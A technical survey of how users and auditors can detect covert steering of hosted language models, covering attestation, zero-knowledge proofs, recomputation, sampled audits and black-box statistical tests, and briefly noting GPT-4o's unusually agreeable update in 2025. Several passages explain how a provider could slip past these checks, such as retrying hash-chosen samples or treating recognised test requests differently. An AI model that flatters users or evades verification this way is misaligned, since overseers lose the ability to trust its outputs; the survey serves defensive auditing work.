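A gateway that only forwards ciphertext cannot add a hidden prompt or rewrite an answer. But many commercial gateways have to read each request to choose a provider and translate it into that provider's format.

Translating requests between API formats can change what a model does, even when nobody intends it. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that translate between the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5%) looked valid but had silently changed information about prompts, roles or tools that the target format could have preserved. In a separate experiment, one program deleted a system instruction that disabled a tool. A Gemini model refused to use the tool in all 11 cases with the instruction and in none without it. The requests were synthetic,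 so 18.5% is not an estimate of the rate in real traffic. Still, a customer who notices a strange answer through a gateway should consider a translation error before suspecting covert steering.

If the provider signs its responses, the user can detect deliberate changes to them. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the parts of a response that an agent will carry out, such as a command or a file edit. A small program on the user's machine verifies the signature before the agent acts. The program also signs outgoing requests so that the provider can detect changes to them.

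Gateways often reformat messages harmlessly, which would break an ordinary signature. Luo and colleagues therefore convert the relevant fields to a standard form before signing them. The user's program also keeps a record of which routes should carry signatures and treats a missing one as a failure, so a gateway cannot avoid the check by removing the signature. In tests on a widely used gateway, the system rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to response time.

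The basic signature does not cover ordinary prose, such as a recommendation of accounting software. An optional layer encrypts the body of the message but leaves the routing information readable. Neither layer prevents the provider from steering answers, because the provider can sign a steered answer as easily as any other.

Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, instead put the part of the gateway that reads requests inside a TEE. The customer sends it a contract:

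C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

A route specifies the provider, model, account and web address. R₀ is the list of routes on which a request may start, R is the list of all permitted routes, F is the list of failures that justify moving from one route to another, k is the maximum number of attempts, and h is the hash of an agreed price list. For example, a customer can allow provider B only after provider A has timed out. If the gateway goes straight to B, the customer's software rejects the result, even though B's route is in R.

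After each response, the attested program signs a record of the routes it tried, the usage and the charge, along with a hash of the complete response. The extra processing added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile in a controlled test. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, but each used only one route, so Wang and Tian tested the fallback rules only outside live use.

In the running example, the contract would stop a gateway from diverting flagged requests to its own machine, because that machine's address would not be on the list. But the record cannot show what software the real provider runs at the approved address, so the customer also needs an attestation from the host.

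### Attestation delay and lost throughput

Attestation takes a second or two, but the server need not repeat it for every question. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds for the processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU, plus 0.015 seconds for the application. These figures are probably too low, because they ran the verification service on the same machine and had to skip some checks on their pre-production hardware. *OpenPcc* used Intel's service over the internet and measured 2.03 seconds, or 3.31 on a cold start.

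If N requests share one attestation, *OpenPcc*'s average delay per request is

(2,032 / N + 1.53) milliseconds

which comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests. Reusing a token for longer saves time but makes the evidence older. With a five-minute token, someone could change the server in the fourth minute and the client would not notice, unless the measured software prevents such changes.

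Running the GPU in confidential mode slows serving more than attestation does. Schambach and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200 and compared the protected system with an unprotected one. Confidential mode cut throughput by between 35.0% and 62.8%, with smaller losses when the server processed more requests at once. The first token took between 11.2% and 38.3% longer to arrive. Their attestation software added no measurable further slowdown.

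*OpenPcc* reports a median throughput loss of only 3.78% for a similar model on an H100, and a 6.73% longer wait for the first token. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *OpenPcc* compared its system with an unprotected server that already included a gateway and its message handling. In the heaviest test, those components slowed each stream from 63 to 26 tokens per second before any protection was on. Schambach and colleagues also used more compact weights and an engine optimised for Nvidia's hardware, which leaves less computing time to absorb a delay.

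Much of that delay comes from encrypting and copying data between the processor and the GPU. If a step normally takes g milliseconds and confidential mode adds c, the share of throughput lost is

c / (g + c)

If c is 2 milliseconds, a step of 3 milliseconds loses 40% and a step of 50 milliseconds loses about 4%. A busy service with large batches should therefore lose less than a lightly used one. Intel and AMD have designed faster protected connections, but Schambach and colleagues write that Nvidia does not yet support them on its confidential GPUs. Both tests used Nvidia Hopper chips. Apple's service on Google Cloud uses newer Blackwell chips, and the losses may differ there.

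### Who has to cooperate

The chip maker has to put signing keys in its hardware, publish reference measurements and revoke versions that turn out to be insecure. The host has to run its machines in confidential mode and give up the shell access its engineers use to fix problems. The developer has to include prompts, vectors and trigger rules in the measurements, and either publish them or let an attested auditor test them. An independent log operator has to preserve every release.

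Attestation protects users only if the client software refuses to connect to a server that fails the checks. That software often comes from the company whose servers it checks. Apple, for example, writes the code that iPhones use to verify Apple's servers. A business that builds an app on an attested model would usually run the checks on its own server, and its customers would have to trust the result. Researchers can reduce this dependence by inspecting the client, or by writing an independent one where the provider allows it.

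Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current TEEs, and chip makers generally reply that TEEs are not meant to prevent such attacks. That reply is less reassuring to a user worried about the host than to a host worried about intruders, because the host has physical access to the servers. Imamura recommends using a cloud provider with no interest in cheating. Apple photographs server components in high resolution, fits tamper switches and has an outside observer monitor the checks that its servers undergo in the data centre.

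Frequent updates also make the log hard to review. A provider that makes 200 changes a week to its serving stack would add about 10,400 entries a year, and few outside reviewers could keep up. Wang and Tian attest a gateway program that rarely changes and send it separately signed policies, so a new price or route doesn't require a new software image. A model host could reduce the reviewers' work by handling prompts and steering rules the same way, and reviewers could concentrate on policies that favour a third party.

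Hosts that use accelerators other than Nvidia's have fewer options. *OpenPcc* and the system by Schambach and colleagues both depend on Nvidia's confidential GPUs, while Google's TPUs rely on Google's own attestation. For some hardware, customers therefore cannot get evidence from a chip maker that is independent of the host.

There is also little public evidence on large clusters. *OpenPcc*, CORDE and Schambach and colleagues each tested a single GPU, whereas a trillion-parameter model needs more than a dozen. Each GPU has to produce valid attestation evidence, and the host has to protect the activations that pass between them. A single unattested GPU could add the vector if it ran layer 15.

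## Proving or recomputing individual answers

A user who relies on attestation still has to trust the chip maker's keys and trust the host to keep its machines physically secure. Some cryptographers think users shouldn't have to trust either, and want evidence that a particular model with particular settings produces the answer from a particular request. Such evidence would hold regardless of who ran the computation or on what hardware. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt from the provider can't provide this evidence, because it is only a statement by the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

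The provider can prove the computation mathematically, someone else can repeat it, or an auditor can check a random sample of answers. Researchers designed most of these methods to catch providers that cut costs, for example by selling access to a large model but serving a smaller one. A steering vector saves no computation, so several of the methods are weaker against it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

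A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. Here the statement is that a model with specific committed weights produced a given answer to a given request.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. After answering a request, it writes out the computation as a long list of additions, multiplications and table look-ups, and commits to the intermediate results. It then encodes these results as polynomials that satisfy a certain equation everywhere only if every step is correct. Checking the equation everywhere would take too long, so the verifier checks it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks from F possible points, a false claim passes with probability of at most

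d / F

Song's system picks one of about 2^192 points. For a polynomial of degree about a million, or 2^20, a false claim has at most a 1 in 2^172 chance of passing this check. In practice the point comes from a hash of the provider's commitments, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the provider. Random masks hide the weights and the intermediate results.

The verifier needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. In the running example, the operator could not produce a valid proof of the whole computation for any answer that the vector had changed, because adding a vector at layer 15 is not one of the committed steps.

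The obstacle is the time needed to compute a proof. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. If every token needed its own pass, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) reports a time below 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. The protocols in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) are faster but give weaker guarantees. One ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

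FlashProve, released in 2026 by a team other than Song's, can prove answers from a 400-billion-parameter model. Song cites a proving time per GPU of 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time a model takes to read a text in one pass. An ordinary pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes a fraction of a second, so zkLLM's 13-minute proof took at least a thousand times as long. On this rough comparison, proving time relative to an ordinary pass has fallen more than tenfold in two years.

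It may already be lower. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced that it had made such proofs practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the company's early figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU. But Attestable had not named its proof system or released what outsiders would need to repeat the test.

Most full proofs also describe a slightly different computation from the one customers use. Commercial engines calculate with floating-point numbers, rounding at every step, whereas the proof systems use whole numbers. The two versions can therefore produce different tokens, and then an honest provider cannot prove its own answer. Song also points out that the earlier systems do not cover hidden prompts.

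### Running the model again

If the weights are public, a verifier can check an answer by running the model again. But honest runs also differ, because a busy server adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one engine answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. A useful check has to distinguish this noise from a real change.

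*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks an answer by comparing the model's largest activations, which rounding disturbs least. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last layer and their positions. It fits a polynomial through these 128 points and sends the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes, whereas the full activations would need 262 kilobytes. The verifier runs the request and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. It then compares its own largest values with the provider's, and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in rough size or if the finer digits differ too much.

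Ong and colleagues say they want to catch providers that add an undisclosed system prompt to serve their commercial goals. In their experiments, the method detected every change of prompt, model or precision, with no false alarms. A vector added at layer 15 would also change the last layer's activations, so the method would probably detect it, although they did not test this.

However, matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability". This limitation hardly matters if the suspected provider is trying to save money, since it must run the full model to produce valid activations. But a provider that wants to sell recommendations may be willing to pay for running the full model.

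Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. Many engines sample by adding random noise to every logit and picking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ the noise and T the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the noise, it can repeat the draw. It then measures the gap

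δ = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

which is zero when the two agree. In honest runs they agree on more than 98% of tokens.

This works well against the earlier logit shift, which raised one product's chance of being recommended from 50% to 62%. With the noise fixed, the shift changes the recommended product in about 12 answers out of 100. The verifier has evidence of steering in each of those 12, because its copy of the model recommends the rival. The other 88 answers are what an unsteered model would have given.

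However, averaging over a long answer can easily hide one odd token. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a faulty sampler that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the leading candidates. They detected the fault in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they could not detect it from the average gap when the sampler chose between only the top two tokens, but they could with a score that emphasised rare, large gaps. The faulty sampler was the closest of their tests to steering. The others covered compressed weights, a compressed memory cache, wrong seeds and a slightly wrong temperature.

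The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the provider's sampling code. It also needs the seed, unless the request requires the model to pick the most likely token every time. Outsiders can therefore check a host that runs open weights with a known prompt, but not a company that keeps its model secret. That company's security team could still recompute a random sample of logged answers on separate machines, and might discover an employee's steering vector even if the employee had bypassed the change log.

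### Auditing a random sample of answers

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can audit a secret model with little extra computation, because the provider has to prove only a few answers. The provider publishes a hash of a high-precision reference version of the model. While answering each request, it records the logits used to choose each token and sends the user a commitment to them. An auditor submits questions that look like any customer's, and demands a proof only after receiving the answers and commitments. The provider then runs the reference model over the same tokens and proves how far the recorded logits differ from the reference ones.

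The auditor does not need the weights. In the prototype, however, the provider produces the proof inside a TEE on an Intel processor, so the auditor still has to trust Intel. Replacing the TEE with a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust but take more computation.

Suppose a provider cheats on a share α of requests, and an audit of a cheated answer exposes it with probability r. The number of audits that leaves the provider a chance η of escaping is

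N = log η / log(1 − αr)

With α at 10%, r at 1% and η at 5%, this comes to about 3,000 audits, however many requests the service handles. An audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one, but audits are so rare that the main overhead is recording logits, which reduced throughput by 1% or less.

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attacks that increase its computing costs. The running example does not meet the first assumption. If one request in 10,000 concerns accounting software, the same formula requires about three million audits, which would take nearly three years at 3,000 a day. An auditor who asked only about accounting software would need about 300 audits.

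Both figures assume that r is still 1%, which nobody has measured for a steering vector. Raising one product's probability from 50% to 62% moves the probabilities at that token by 12 percentage points. In honest runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, only 0.017% of tokens moved by more than 10 points. When the model ran at lower precision, the fault that Guo and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch, 1.7% did. One steered token in a 200-token answer is 0.5% of the tokens, which might not be enough to flag the answer. But if the auditor pooled several hundred answers about accounting software, moves of more than 10 points would be about 30 times as common as in honest runs.

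### FlashProve-Next

Song's design, published in November 2026, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, and covers hidden prompts as well as weights. It works with the ordinary floating-point engine. The provider commits to its configuration in a single public identifier:

model_id = H(s, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg)

Here, s is a random number. C_W is a commitment to the weights in the form that the proofs use, and C_raw is a commitment to the weights as deployed. C_cfg is a commitment to the hidden prompts, the sampling settings and the key that generates the sampling noise, so the identifier changes if the provider changes a hidden prompt.

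While the model answers, read-only hooks record the inputs and outputs of its matrix multiplications and the activations that pass from layer to layer. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record, and a hash of the commitments selects random parts of it for checking. For each selected part, the proof shows that the output follows from the recorded input, give or take a permitted rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, weighted by cost, the probability that k samples include at least one faulty part is

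1 − (1 − σ)^k

By default, Song sets σ at 0.5 and takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated tokens, and the choice of tokens. A provider that got half of any pool wrong would escape one check with probability 2^−105. It might try again with fresh commitments, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any such answer passes is then below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. If an outsider instead supplies a random number after the provider has committed to its record, retrying becomes much harder, and 51 samples per pool are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

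Using these 153 samples, Song proved a complete answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The 8-megabyte proof took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce and 10.76 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Song also reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds, but for a test circuit with only 64 rows. Including preparation, proving the answer took the provider 570 seconds, about 103 times the 5.54 seconds needed to generate it.

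That ratio looks no better than FlashProve's, but the two have different baselines, since generating an answer token by token takes much longer than reading it in one pass. The number of samples doesn't grow with model size, so the relative overhead may be lower for large models. Song has not yet shown this. The largest model with a complete proof has 4 billion parameters, and that test used only six samples.

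### Steering that saves no computation

Song's threshold is suited to detecting cost-cutting. A provider that substitutes a smaller model or compresses all the weights gets most of the computation wrong, and one that stays below the threshold saves less than half of it. An operator selling recommendations doesn't need to get half the computation wrong. In the running example, the operator pays for the full model, adds 4,096 numbers at one layer, and might change only a product name in the answer.

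The commitment rules out a secretly added prompt, whatever the threshold. The prover must open the whole hidden configuration in every proof instead of sampling it, so adding even one sentence for flagged requests would make the proof fail. In one of Song's 13 tests of cheating, the provider tampered with the hidden prompt, and the verifier rejected the result. Routing to another model would make nearly every sampled part wrong. An adapter that alters most layers would probably fail the check too, but one that alters a single layer resembles a steering vector.

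The vector itself falls below the threshold. Later layers would process the altered activations correctly, so the only false step is the one at layer 15. Song's accounting also charges an error to the parts of the model that depend on it, up to three steps further on. A 32-layer model has 64 such parts, two per layer, so about four of them would count as wrong, or 6% of the computation. (This assumes that the vector exceeds the permitted rounding error, which is typically under 3%. A vector strong enough to change recommendations probably would.)

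A logit shift that changes one token in a 200-token answer makes only 0.5% of the token choices wrong. Song's first stated non-goal is protection against small token changes when the provider has run the full computation. The table applies the detection formula to these cases. Song did not test a steering vector, so the figures for it are estimates.

| Form of steering | Share that counts as wrong | Guaranteed to fail? | Chance that one proof exposes it, with 51 or 105 samples per pool |
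|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hidden prompt | Every proof checks the prompt in full | Yes | Practically certain |
| Routing to another model | Nearly all | Yes | Practically certain |
| Vector at layer 15 | About 6% of the computation | No | 96% or 99.9% |
| One changed token in 200 | 0.5% of token choices | No | 23% or 41% |
| Slanted retrieved text | None | No | None |
| Bias in the committed configuration | None | No | None |

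A 99.9% chance of detection applies only to a single attempt. If a hash chooses the samples, a provider can discard an unfavourable draw and start again, and on average it would need fewer than 900 tries to get the vector through. The guarantee for errors above the threshold still holds after 2^64 tries. The 99.9% figure is therefore meaningful only if an outsider supplies the random number and the user or auditor has already stored the provider's commitment, both of which Song's design allows.

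The provider could instead lower the threshold. By Song's formula, it would need roughly 1,100 samples per pool instead of 105 to guarantee detection of a 6% error, and the work of proving rises roughly in line with the number of samples. By the same formula, detecting the single changed token would take more samples than the answer has tokens, so checking every token would be simpler.

Even then, the rounding tolerance leaves the provider some leeway to choose between tokens whose scores are almost equal. Song's estimate of this leeway at a temperature of 1 implies that a provider could raise a product's chance of being recommended from 50% to at most about 50.5%. That would add 5,000 recommendations in a million, compared with 122,000 for the earlier logit shift.

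The problems in the last two rows of the table are harder to fix with more samples. Song's proofs establish which retrieved text entered the model, but not that it was true or fairly selected. A provider could also put a preference for one vendor into its hidden prompt, commit to that prompt, and still produce a valid proof for every answer. Outsiders could not read the prompt, so they would need an auditor or a certificate like the one Imamura proposes.

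### Who would produce, check and pay for proofs

The host has to produce the proofs, because only the host has the record of each computation. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware defence that customers could adopt against a provider without its cooperation. A large customer or a regulator could still make proofs a condition of doing business, though the host would presumably pass on the cost.

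Proving every answer would multiply that cost by about 100 at Song's measured ratio, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, which would roughly double the computing bill. In the running example, each steered answer would then have about a 1% chance of exposing the operator. After 300 such answers, the chance of at least one failed proof would be about 95%. An outsider has to choose which answers to prove, but only after the provider has committed to all of them. Customers also have to treat a missing proof as a warning, because a provider that cannot prove an answer can blame an outage.

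Checking takes far fewer resources. Anyone with an ordinary computer can verify one of Song's proofs, but recomputing an answer takes a GPU and a copy of the weights. Individual users are unlikely to do either often. A consumer group or trade association could check a sample for its members. With open weights, it could start today with the simplest version of DiFR, by sending requests that tell the model to pick the most likely token each time. A dishonest host might handle those requests properly and steer the rest, so the group would eventually also need the host's seeds.

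These methods most constrain a host that runs someone else's model, and employees or intruders who alter a system after the company has committed to it. They also constrain a gateway, because Song's proofs are tied to the exact request and answer. If the gateway rewrites either one, the user's copy no longer matches the proof. The developer's management can still choose what to commit to, including weights trained to favour one vendor.

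## Testing a served model from outside

Proofs and attestation both depend on the host's cooperation, and a host that covertly steers its users has little reason to cooperate. Supporters of outside testing think nobody should have to wait for that cooperation. Anyone with an account can send a service many questions and compare its answers with those of a model they trust. These black-box tests already work on commercial services, and testers don't need the provider's permission or let it choose the questions. The evidence is weaker than a proof or attestation because the tests can show, with a known risk of error, that a service behaves differently from the trusted model, but usually not why.

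### Comparing a service with a reference model

A model normally picks its tokens at random, so two honest copies will answer the same question differently. Testers therefore have to compare collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of observations could have the same source. They collect one sample of answers from the service and another from a reference, such as published weights running on their own machine. For each prompt, they estimate

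MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are answers from the reference, z and z′ are answers from the service, E is an average over pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers match. If both samples come from the same model, answers match as often between the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a result chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate.

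Gao and colleagues simulated this with sets of 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected compressed weights or a watermark about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester might therefore detect an adapter that the host loads for everyone, even with prompts unrelated to the adapter's training data. That would not work in the running example, because the unmodified model would handle every Wikipedia passage.

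The 2024 audit of companies serving Meta's Llama models used this method. Microsoft Azure's and Together AI's endpoints passed every test, while Perplexity's failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a cofounder of Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

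Testers can work with much shorter answers. In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Bruckner asks models for single words, such as a random number between 1 and 100. The models don't choose randomly, and each has its own bias. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages and measured the distance between their answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from two different models.

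The full test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors, with the threshold set to make the two rates equal. With about 120 questions, the error rate was 10.6%. Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as models typically are to themselves. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The method excludes models that always reason before they answer, including some flagship ones, because hidden reasoning changes the distribution of answers.

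Whether these tests reveal a hidden prompt depends on the model. In October, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked 16 current models five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, and detected nearly every case where one model had been substituted for another. They then kept the correct model and changed its prompt or settings in up to 26 ways. Some minor changes, a category that included neutral system prompts, often made GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash fail. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of tests after every minor change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash also passed every test after some of the largest changes. A failed test may therefore point to a hidden prompt, but a pass does not rule one out.

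Miao and colleagues can also estimate how often a gateway diverts requests to another model. If it diverts a share π, the mixture of answers is

θ = (1 − π)θ₀ + πθₛ

where θ₀ is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and θₛ that from the substitute. The tester picks the substitute and the value of π that fit the answers best. In simulations with 500 answers per question, the typical error was below two percentage points. The formula assumes that the gateway diverts the same share of every kind of request. A gateway that diverted only questions about accounting software would divert none of these, and the estimate would be about zero.

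Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, an August paper from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, measure how large a difference is as well as whether it exists. They send 12 fixed prompts repeatedly, sort the answers into categories and, with a correction for small samples, calculate

D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the service's answers in category i and pᵢ is the probability that the reference gives that category. DeepSeek's own service scored approximately zero against itself. Six other hosts of the same model scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and all six failed the test.

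A logit shift that raises a product's share from 50% to 62% scores 0.03 on the question it affects, about a quarter of the smallest average difference among the six hosts. An operator could therefore profitably steer recommendations with a change much smaller than the differences already present at every host. Wu and colleagues do not know what caused those differences, and their test cannot identify the cause.

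An average can also hide occasional large errors, for instance when one faulty machine handles a few of the requests. Wu and colleagues therefore collect 20 answers of 500 tokens each from every host and measure how improbable each token is under the reference model. The host StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven hosts but the second-largest maximum. Twenty answers are too few to estimate how often such large deviations occur.

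Karvonen and colleagues describe a different approach, used in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026). For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's token among those from the local copy. If the models match, every rank should be equally common across prompts.

| Method | Requests to the service | Reference the tester needs |
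|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 per test | Published weights, or an earlier sample from the same service |
| Bruckner | About 120 for the short version | A trusted deployment, such as the developer's own API |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted deployment |
| Wu and colleagues | 600 short answers and 20 long ones | A trusted deployment that reveals token probabilities |
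| *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | 100 | A local copy of the weights, with access to its logits |

### Monitoring a service for changes

A tester who has no trusted copy of a model can use the service's own past answers as the reference. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after an update, and OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that users could not tell which version they had, and that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

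Regular checks could at least show when such a change happened. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a service 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run every four hours, would produce about nine false alarms a month even if the service never changed. Stability Monitor instead adds up evidence across tests and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. It then uses the latest answers as its new baseline.

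In trials on the team's own server, the system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a real but innocent change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only 15 requests per check because they choose prompts on which the model is almost evenly torn between two tokens. The model divides its logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so if one token leads the other by Δ, its probability is

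p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

When two tokens tie exactly for first place, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If someone raises one token's logit by 0.5, its probability becomes 62% at a temperature of 1 but 99.3% at 0.1, so a low temperature makes a slight change obvious. Chauvin and colleagues found prompts suitable for this test for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints by trying short inputs three times each and keeping those that gave varying answers.

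Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Such monitoring could also help honest providers. The researchers cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

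Monitoring cannot detect a covert steering vector that was already active when the tester recorded the baseline. A daily check has only about a 4% chance of falling during a change that lasts an hour. The test prompts must also trigger the steering, and a single meaningless token is unlikely to do that.

### Backend changes are normal

Testers also have to distinguish steering from the routine changes that any large service makes. OpenAI's older API returns a short code, called a system fingerprint, with each answer. According to OpenAI, this code identifies the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using one account and keeping the prompt, random seed and other settings fixed.

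The study found between 37 and 223 different codes per name. Even the dated version gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which researchers and auditors would normally treat as fixed, had 37. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers. Only the time varied on the user's side, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's systems.

This is not evidence of covert steering. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes cover, and ordinary differences in hardware or serving software could produce new ones. The study did not measure whether the answers changed along with the codes. A provider controls what it reports, so it could add a steering vector and keep sending the same code. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer API omits it.

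Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside tests have to tolerate this background noise, and that existing methods were not designed to. The noise also makes old audits harder to rely on. An auditor who approved a model in March cannot tell from its name whether customers still get the same system in May. Comparisons between hosts are noisy as well. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of deployments of the same model and found that ten of them differed more than some pairs of different models did.

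A more promising approach, suggested by Camargo, is to compare a service with a reference and check whether the differences concentrate on political topics, companies or particular groups of users. Suppose a host's recommendations differ from the reference by about three percentage points for printers and garden tools, in no consistent direction, but by 12 points for accounting software, always towards the same vendor. Compressed weights or new hardware would not easily explain that pattern. The tester would still need enough answers on each subject to measure the difference.

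### How many answers a tester needs

Suppose a tester suspects the accounting assistant and knows that the unsteered model recommends the vendor 50% of the time when asked to choose between two products. The number of answers needed to detect a different share is approximately

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the known share and p₁ is the steered share. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting steering. With p₀ at 50% and p₁ at 62%, n is about 130 answers, which one person could collect in an afternoon.

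If the tester doesn't know the 50% baseline and has to estimate it by sampling the reference model, the same test takes about 270 answers from each model. Most models also start with stronger preferences, which makes the same shift harder to detect. If the unsteered model already recommends the vendor 90% of the time, the same logit shift raises the share to only 93.7%, and the tester needs about 460 answers even if they know the 90% exactly.

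Detecting steering may be easier if the host lets users set the temperature. Suppose the tester finds a question about accounting software on which the reference model is evenly split between two products. If the host applies the shift before the temperature, nearly every answer at a temperature of 0.1 will name the favoured product. An evenly split model would give ten identical answers only about once in 512 attempts. Chauvin and colleagues did not try their method on steering, but it seems worth testing for this purpose.

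All these figures assume that the tester knows which subject to ask about. Suppose a rule affects 0.03% of traffic, the share Anthropic expected for its hidden Fable safeguard, and the tester sends requests that resemble ordinary traffic. The chance of meeting the rule at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. Someone who guesses the subject needs far fewer. If the rule applies to half of the prompts that a tester writes about designing AI chips, five prompts give a 97% chance of meeting it.

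Triggering a steering rule is also much easier than noticing it, because a single recommendation of a reasonable product is not evidence of steering. If the rule affects 0.03% of random traffic, a tester would have to send about 430,000 requests to collect 130 affected answers. Each request would concern a different question, which would make the shift harder to measure.

A compromise is to list subjects that someone might pay to influence and test each one. With 200 product categories and the usual 5% false-positive limit, about ten would fail by chance even if none were steered. Dividing the limit by 200 solves this but raises the number of answers needed to about 350 per category, or 70,000 in total. An organisation with a modest budget can manage that, and it can retest any failed category before publishing. The list will miss narrower triggers, such as a rule that applies only to firms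 with fewer than ten employees. A provider may also respond differently to requests it recognises as tests, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

### What the answers reveal about the cause

Suppose the tester finds that the assistant recommends the vendor 62% of the time. The operator might be adding a vector, or the developer might have trained the preference into the weights. Camargo proves that the tester cannot tell which from the answers alone.

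The proof takes only a few lines. Let P(w) be the probability that the unmodified model gives token w, and Q(w) the probability that an operator would like it to have. The operator can add

λs(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

to each token's logit. This multiplies P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which leaves exactly Q(w). The only restriction is that the operator cannot produce a token to which the original model gives no chance at all. Now imagine a different model whose weights give the probabilities Q with no steering. Both services produce the same answers equally often, so even an unlimited number of questions would not distinguish them. In the two-product example, the operator adds 0.22 to one logit and subtracts 0.28 from the other, or simply adds 0.5 to the first, and matches a model trained to prefer that product 62% of the time.

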